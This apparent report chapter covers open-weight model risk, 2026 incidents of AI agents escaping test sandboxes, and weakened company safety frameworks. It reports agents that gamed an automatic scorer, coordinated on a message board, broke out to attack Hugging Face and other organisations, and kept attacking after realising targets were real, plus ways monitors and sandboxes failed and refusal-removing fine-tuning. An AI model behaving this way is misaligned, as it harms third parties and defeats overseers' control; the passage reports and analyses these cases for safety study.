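A developer that later finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected model but can't make anyone switch to it. This permanence is also one of the attractions of open weights. No provider can change or discontinue a hospital's copy of a model, and the hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company.

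Staged release doesn't work for open weights either, because they become available to everyone at once. OpenAI could pause its long-running model in 2026 because it controlled access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model needs evidence that the model is safe before releasing it, and that evidence has to cover the ways other people might modify it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that such tests examine only the model as released, which a determined attacker would alter.

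The OpenAI researchers therefore acted as attackers. They assumed a technically skilled group with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss further to stop it refusing harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Because the built-in safeguard offered no protection in the worst case, the argument for release had to depend on what the model could do.

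The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused | Little or no gain |
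| Altered gpt-oss against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | No better on any test |
| Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Altered gpt-oss against human experts | Better on one written test, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | No human baseline, but no model completed a simulated network attack without hints |

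The true worst case could be worse than this. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might restore biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The comparison with other open-weight models, however, probably overestimates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same extra training.

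Few developers have published anything as thorough. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

### A claim about marginal risk

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists without it, and it is much weaker than a claim that the model is safe. OpenAI gave no probability or time period for it, even though people will be able to use the weights indefinitely.

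It makes sense to measure marginal risk, because an attacker who can already download an equally good model gains nothing from another one. But the result depends on which models exist when the comparison is made. The table shows scores from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general capability.

| Model | Weights | Released | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
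| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2 to 154.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Open | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

On this index, gpt-oss was behind the best open-weight models from the start, and the gap has since grown. If biological ability has followed general ability, gpt-oss's marginal risk today is probably even smaller than in 2025. The index doesn't measure biology separately.

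The same table shows how a series of small improvements, each reassuring on its own, can add up to a large change. From Qwen3 Thinking to DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, each step is small enough for the uncertainty ranges to overlap, so each developer could have argued that its model did not clearly advance the frontier. Together the steps add almost six points and take open-weight models past o3. The claim that an altered gpt-oss would generally remain below o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but by early 2026 anyone could download a model with a higher general score than o3.

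Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because successive releases could gradually reach a dangerous level. A fixed threshold such as "High" stays the same when competitors release new models. But a developer who stops at the threshold may prevent very little harm if a competitor has already published a model beyond it.

The worst-case estimate can also go out of date. MIRI (2024), a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out that new prompting methods, tools and further training can raise a published model above the level of risk its developer accepted. OpenAI assumed an attacker with the methods and prices of 2025, but a future attacker will probably get more out of the model for the same money.

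### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Its May 2026 estimate was four months.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the longer estimate doesn't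 show that the gap has widened again.

Measuring the lag in months can obscure large differences in ability. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured, and AISI doesn't claim to know whether open-weight models will catch up after the usual lag. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models.

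### A promise from one developer

Suppose the filters on a hosted model let through about ten of the 10,000 people who seriously try to get instructions for a weapon. A few months later, somebody publishes an equally capable model, and 500 of the 10,000 use that model instead, with its safeguards removed. About 510 people now succeed. If the first developer makes its filters ten times better, the total falls only to about 501.

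The first developer's guarantee about its own service may still be true, but it covers less of the overall danger as other models catch up. If they lag the most capable closed model by six months, attackers could get similar help elsewhere during the second half of a one-year guarantee for that model. Filters such as Anthropic's are still useful during the lag, which AISI regards as time for defenders to prepare.

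Developers don't always control their closed models either. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 13 October 2026, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* that Anthropic's representative, Lord Booth-Smith, said the company would withdraw a model if a British security agency or AISI gave it convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company could halt a model's release or training if it controlled the model. Both said their ability to switch off a model depends on who hosts it, because other companies also run their models.

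A developer that wants to withdraw an open-weight model can't contact everyone who has downloaded it, because nobody has a list of them. With a hosted model, the developer at least knows which companies to ask. The committee's November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists ten gaps in the UK's approach, including weak safeguards for irreversible releases and the lack of a power to halt deployment.

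Such a power would have limited reach. The UK government rejected a proposed "kill switch" in September and said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch to prevent misuse of open-weight models, but a weaker argument against having one for models that companies run in British data centres.

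### Defences outside the model

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people usually can't tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. The danger depends on who sends the email, to whom and with what link attached, and the model may have none of this information. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the email systems that detect fraudulent messages.

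The argument is strongest when harmful and harmless requests look alike. It is weaker for complete instructions for a biological weapon, which few people have a good reason to want. A model's abilities still matter, because a more capable model can help more attackers succeed in the same circumstances.

Defences outside the model work whichever model an attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If such screening stopped nine in ten of the 510 people in the example, 51 would remain, a far greater improvement than the first developer could achieve with better filters. But attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so a few such companies could undo much of the benefit. Screening also wouldn't stop an attacker who doesn't need to order DNA.

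Software companies can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before open-weight models can exploit them. At the October hearing, Booth-Smith said that Anthropic's Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This greatly helps defenders only if they can repair the important ones in time.

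Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Faster updates would shorten this dangerous period, though many organisations have equipment they can't update quickly or at all.

There may be even less time to respond to biological threats. Outbreak monitoring can detect a new disease only after it has begun to spread, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Good preparation could save many lives in a pandemic but would not prevent it, so the case for resilience is weaker here than for fraud or most hacking.

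For catastrophic harms, the last chance to control an open-weight model is before its release. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* argues that no law can both address catastrophic risk and let anyone publish any model regardless of what the government decides. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company has never sought a ban on open-weight models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. These positions are compatible because a government could restrict only the dangerous models, but it would still have to decide which models are dangerous and who should make that judgement.

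*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment, but finds that developers have no common standard for deciding when to release a model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more advanced systems. Tiers could prevent a catastrophe only if every developer able to build a dangerous model followed them, including those in other countries, because a single full release would give everyone access.

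## Test environments that were supposed to be sealed

Before releasing a model, developers test how dangerous it could be. They usually turn off filters and other safeguards for these tests, because these would hide what the model can do. They rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated test environment that is supposed to have no way to reach the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations from such environments.

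### What isolation assumes

Isolating a test environment is meant to guarantee that nothing a model does inside it can affect anything outside. The guarantee is attractive because it should hold however the model behaves, even if the model is hostile. But it depends on four assumptions about the people and equipment around the model.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Staff have configured the environment correctly | A wrong setting leaves a machine online |
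| The developer knows every connection | A service that the model may use has connections of its own |
| Outside partners do what the developer thinks they agreed to do | Each side believes the other has closed a connection |
| Somebody is watching and will stop the test if necessary | An alert arrives and nobody acts on it |

Monitoring limits the damage if a model gets out of the test environment, but doesn't keep it from getting out. Each of the four assumptions proved false at least once in the 2026 incidents.

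### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether two models, working as agents, could find and exploit security weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. The other was a very persistent model meant only for internal research.

The agents had no direct internet access, as OpenAI (2026) stressed in an update of 28 July. But they could install software from an internal service that had connections of its own, so their isolation depended on the security of that service.

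OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another. That failed too, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

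The test was faulty in that it gave many of the agents impossible tasks, which led them to look for a way to trick the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

METR's counts are approximate because its researchers had too many long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report, though METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

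The message board also undermines any risk estimate that treats agents as independent. Hundreds of other agents could use what one agent discovered, and a test of one agent at a time would have missed this.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

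OpenAI had already missed several warnings, which its technical report describes:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service. Staff found signs of a serious compromise the next day and took the service offline.
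- On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems, and on 20 July it found the link to Hugging Face. It made the incident public a day later.

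OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, and nobody stopped it in June.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious one, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

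These models could reach the internet without breaking out. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had left the connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the attacks either.

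For this disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That isn't the failure rate for environments with internet access, because nobody has published how many of the runs were actually online.

The review was also incomplete. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring, but its reliability depends on how well one Claude model recognises another's misconduct.

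Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September it thought that the models had been biased towards that belief and had ignored strong evidence against it. Anthropic had been encouraged that one model stopped when it realised its target was real, but when researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

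Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta made its own disclosure after OpenAI's. AISI had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the test's boundary depended partly on its instructions. AISI told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet, and the model took two actions that AISI had not authorised, OpenAI reported.

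### OpenAI's changes in August

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI described how it was rebuilding its research environments, having paused some training to do so. It now required stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and had added network controls so that a single compromised program or service would not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. It was also investing in using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously.

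OpenAI also expanded its monitoring to cover all trial-and-error training and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

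The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. The amount varies considerably between tasks, and OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring could therefore use much less than 20% of the company's total computing.

### The incident of 20 September

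A month later, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the network restrictions again. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it reached a public chatbot on the live internet.

OpenAI had a safety case for this environment, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was acceptably safe. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the safety case depended on two assumptions: that the model had no way to reach the live internet, and that OpenAI's monitor would notice if it ever did.

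The assumption about internet access was false, and the one about monitoring was partly true. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected the breach after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run within about 50 minutes of the breach. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed.

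OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services by the same general route. The monitor had underrated the severity of some of these cases. Some alerts had also been misread, because an agent that didn't get the information it was looking for seemed not to have got out of the test environment. OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent this kind of access, and stopped all other tool-using work with its most capable models while it tested the fix.

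### What "fixed" meant

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The July repairs could also be called insufficient, since they lasted about a day once the tests resumed.

The July repairs may well have closed the weaknesses they targeted. After the rebuild, the internal service rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but the agents then used a different, previously unknown weakness. A guarantee of isolation has to cover every way out of the environment, and a company's report that it has fixed a fault usually covers only one.

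Three rejected attempts are also very little evidence. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds would be about 63%. Agents that learn from each rejection are harder to stop than a random sample suggests.

Outsiders have had little chance to check such repairs. METR's investigation of the July incident didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that would also examine whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes.

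The evidence that detection has improved is stronger. The table shows how long each incident went unnoticed, including one from June in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal.

| Incident | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic, in a later search | More than six months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic, in its July review | Up to almost four months |
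| Australian health portal | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most five days |
| 20 September | OpenAI's monitor | About 15 minutes |

Faster detection reduces the harm an escaped model can do, but it wouldn't prevent harm that takes less time than the response. The table also covers only incidents that somebody found. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about agents that had got past security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and it expected its review to take months.

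### Isolation that nobody had tested

These incidents are strong evidence against assuming that an environment is isolated, but much weaker evidence that isolation cannot work. Anthropic's models were never isolated, so their attacks did not test how well isolation would have worked. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

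The OpenAI cases are harder to dismiss because the company had put real barriers in place. But the barriers had to let some traffic through, since many tasks needed software packages or web pages, and OpenAI had chosen the barriers based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It was testing the models to find out how good they were at hacking, so it had to decide how strong the barriers should be before it knew what the models could do.

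A computer with no network connection offers a simpler guarantee, though it can run fewer kinds of test. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments with several layers of defence, which OpenAI had asked its strongest models to attack. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses through a deliberate attack is much better than learning of them from a victim, but they show that strong software barriers can still have holes.

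### Independent layers and repeated checks

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI argued that every security goal needs several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, because nobody should assume that any single control is completely reliable. In July, one compromised internal service defeated both the barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between the agents themselves, so the two were not independent layers.

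OpenAI also wrote that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once" (an invariant is a condition that must always hold). Research environments change constantly, and several changes that each look harmless can together open a path to the internet.

An invented example shows why developers need both independent layers and repeated checks. Suppose a barrier is sound on 1 January, but each week there is a 1% chance that some change opens a hole in it. The hole stays open until somebody checks. With two independent barriers, a model can get out only if both have a hole at the same time.

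| Arrangement | Chance of a way out at some point in the year | Average time open |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier, never checked again | 41% | 12 weeks |
| One barrier, checked and repaired at the end of every week | 41% | Half a week |
| Two barriers, never checked again | 17% | 3 weeks |
| Two barriers, checked and repaired at the end of every week | 0.5% | Less than an hour |

Weekly checks on a single barrier greatly reduce the time it is open, but not the chance that it opens at all. A second barrier without checks helps only moderately, because holes accumulate in both. Combining the two measures cuts the chance of an opening about eightyfold. The calculation assumes that the checks find every hole, which no real check does, and that the barriers fail independently.

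The model's own behaviour can serve as another layer, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's results would justify leaving the connection open. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that agents became more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. But about 700 agents took part in the July attack, and a hundredth of that is still seven. Anthropic recreated its most worrying incident as a simulation, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%.

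Monitors can also share a weakness with the model they watch. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that its environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. An alarm that goes off whenever a supposedly offline machine contacts an outside address would be a simpler safeguard, because it would work regardless of what the model concluded about its environment.

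## Company rules that promised to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their models attacked real organisations in 2026. Each company already had a safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models and deciding when to add safeguards, delay or stop. The strongest promise in such a framework is to stop if a model becomes too dangerous for the company's safeguards. Anthropic made that promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

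### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could make a very serious harm much more likely. For each threshold, the company names the safeguards a model must have once it gets there. The company tests its new models, and someone decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company has promised to delay the release or stop training.

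Suppose a company's rules apply to any model that could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and they require such a model to have a filter that outside experts can't get past in 100 hours. A new model reaches that threshold, and the experts get past its filter in 30 hours. A safety committee reports this to the chief executive, who has to hold the model back until the filter meets the requirement.

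A company's promise to stop is a guarantee about what the company will do, which is weaker than a guarantee that the harm won't happen. Even a company that keeps its promise can miss a dangerous ability in testing or require a safeguard that turns out to be too weak.

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to publish one. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

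### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

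Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that would probably keep criminals from stealing it. Before releasing one, it had to red-team the model thoroughly and find no risk of catastrophe. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for a level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such rules, called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

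Anthropic also said in a footnote that a danger in its own models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed it too, since that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom".

The promise had gaps from the start. Anthropic hadn't defined level 4, and had promised only to define it by the time it reached level 3. It also allowed itself to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that the second version widened this exception. Under that version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

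Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay that MIRI published as their own views, that Anthropic also removed an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment depended on what competitors did, which few readers would have guessed from that sentence.

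### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks a required safeguard | It pauses training or delays release | It makes no general promise to pause |
| Competitors are less careful | This is no excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic can't commit to the strictest measures alone |
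| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic will define each level in advance | The whole industry should be able to argue strongly that the risk is contained |
| Information for the public | Model descriptions and evaluation results | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic still promises, in two cases, to delay a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but this delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation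 Anthropic wants to prepare for.

Anthropic is more candid about guarantees than it was in 2023. It expects to keep its models from giving significant help with known biological weapons, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company's board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose.

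The policy keeps changing. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions since February.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had added safeguards in such cases anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

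Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might not be able to provide some of the later safeguards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against top-priority operations by the most capable hacking agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic's underlying argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research.

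This argument assumes that one company's pause would raise the risk from the others. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 4.9% a year. If one developer stops, the total falls to about 3.9%. A catastrophe could still happen, but the risk is about a fifth lower. For the pause to make the world less safe, it would have to raise the risk from each of the other four above about 1.25% a year. That could happen if the others relied on the first company's safety research, or hurried to take its customers. Collman and colleagues object that Anthropic has never published an estimate to show that its work reduces risk overall.

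Every developer can use the same argument. If all five expect the others to carry on, none stops, even if they would all prefer that everyone stop.

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn far more attention than admitting to a high risk in a published report. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own rules without offering anything in return. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

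Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the company had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to describe every increase in risk as small. The old rules could also discourage it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it wouldn't keep, and they note that it hasn't lowered any existing safeguards.

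This is a reasonable defence of the new text, but it also means that the old promise gave much less assurance than it seemed to. Anthropic does credit the old policy with pushing it to develop filters that block help with biological weapons, although these didn't run everywhere they were needed. So the policy reduced risk, but nobody found out whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause.

### How OpenAI decides that a risk is low enough

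OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and the use of AI to improve AI. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

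OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, this also applies during development. The word "sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop wherever it considers the risk small enough, instead of making it as small as possible. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI advertised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The framework lists useful evidence, such as how much effort testers need to get past a safeguard and how quickly staff repair a known weakness. But it gives no pass marks, which OpenAI chooses separately for each release.

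OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses) then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting the group. The board can reverse a decision, but OpenAI doesn't specify when it has to do so.

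Under another clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions allow a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters let through one dangerous request in 1,000, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters let through one in ten. OpenAI could relax its filters until they let through one in 20, fifty times as many as before, and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since attackers could already use the rival's model. OpenAI used the same reasoning about marginal risk when it released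 gpt-oss, and Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to rule it out.

### A test of what the framework demands

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines this wording using affordance theory, which describes what objects make possible for the people who use them. A football, for example, makes a game possible, but only if people find it and know how to play. The paper grades how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI's leadership, advisory group and board committee to reduce risk. The framework can allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and only a demand leaves them no alternative.

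They also compared the risks OpenAI evaluates with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. By their count, the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. In the other 18, it allows OpenAI to evaluate the risk but doesn't request it. They found no demands in the framework, because leadership can bypass the evaluations and reject the advisory group's recommendations.

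This last result depends partly on a very strict definition. One of their reasons is that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but no voluntary framework could pass that test, however tough its rules. Their claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" abilities is also too strong. OpenAI removed the "Medium" label because it had played no part in the company's decisions, and removing it allows such releases without encouraging them.

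Their analysis of who holds power is more useful, because a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" is much weaker if the person who benefits from a release also decides what is sufficient.

### The risk that remains

Collman and colleagues think a framework should make a company answer four questions: how likely it is to fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, how likely it is to fail to detect one, how likely it is to be unable to provide adequate safeguards, and how much risk remains after all the safeguards are in place. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that almost none dealt with these questions. No company stated how much residual risk it would accept.

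Collman and colleagues give persuasion as one example. Anthropic had promised a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any substantial threat, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that leaving a danger out requires a well-supported estimate that the risk is below a stated level, and that poor understanding doesn't justify it. They also warn that blocking 99% of the routes to a catastrophe can leave only a 1% chance of preventing it if the system is good at finding the remaining routes.

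Part of this criticism is out of date, because it is based on OpenAI's framework of December 2023 and Anthropic's of March 2025. OpenAI now requires an assessment of residual risk before it releases a model it rates High, and Anthropic's version 3.0 requires an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards. But neither company has committed to expressing that risk as a number, or to a risk level at which it would stop.

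The obvious objection is that any number would be a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but argue that a company should publish its guess and update it, as NASA does with its estimates of catastrophic failure. Even rough guesses can be informative. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that it failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that its tests missed one, and a 10% chance that its safeguards are inadequate. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one has gone wrong is

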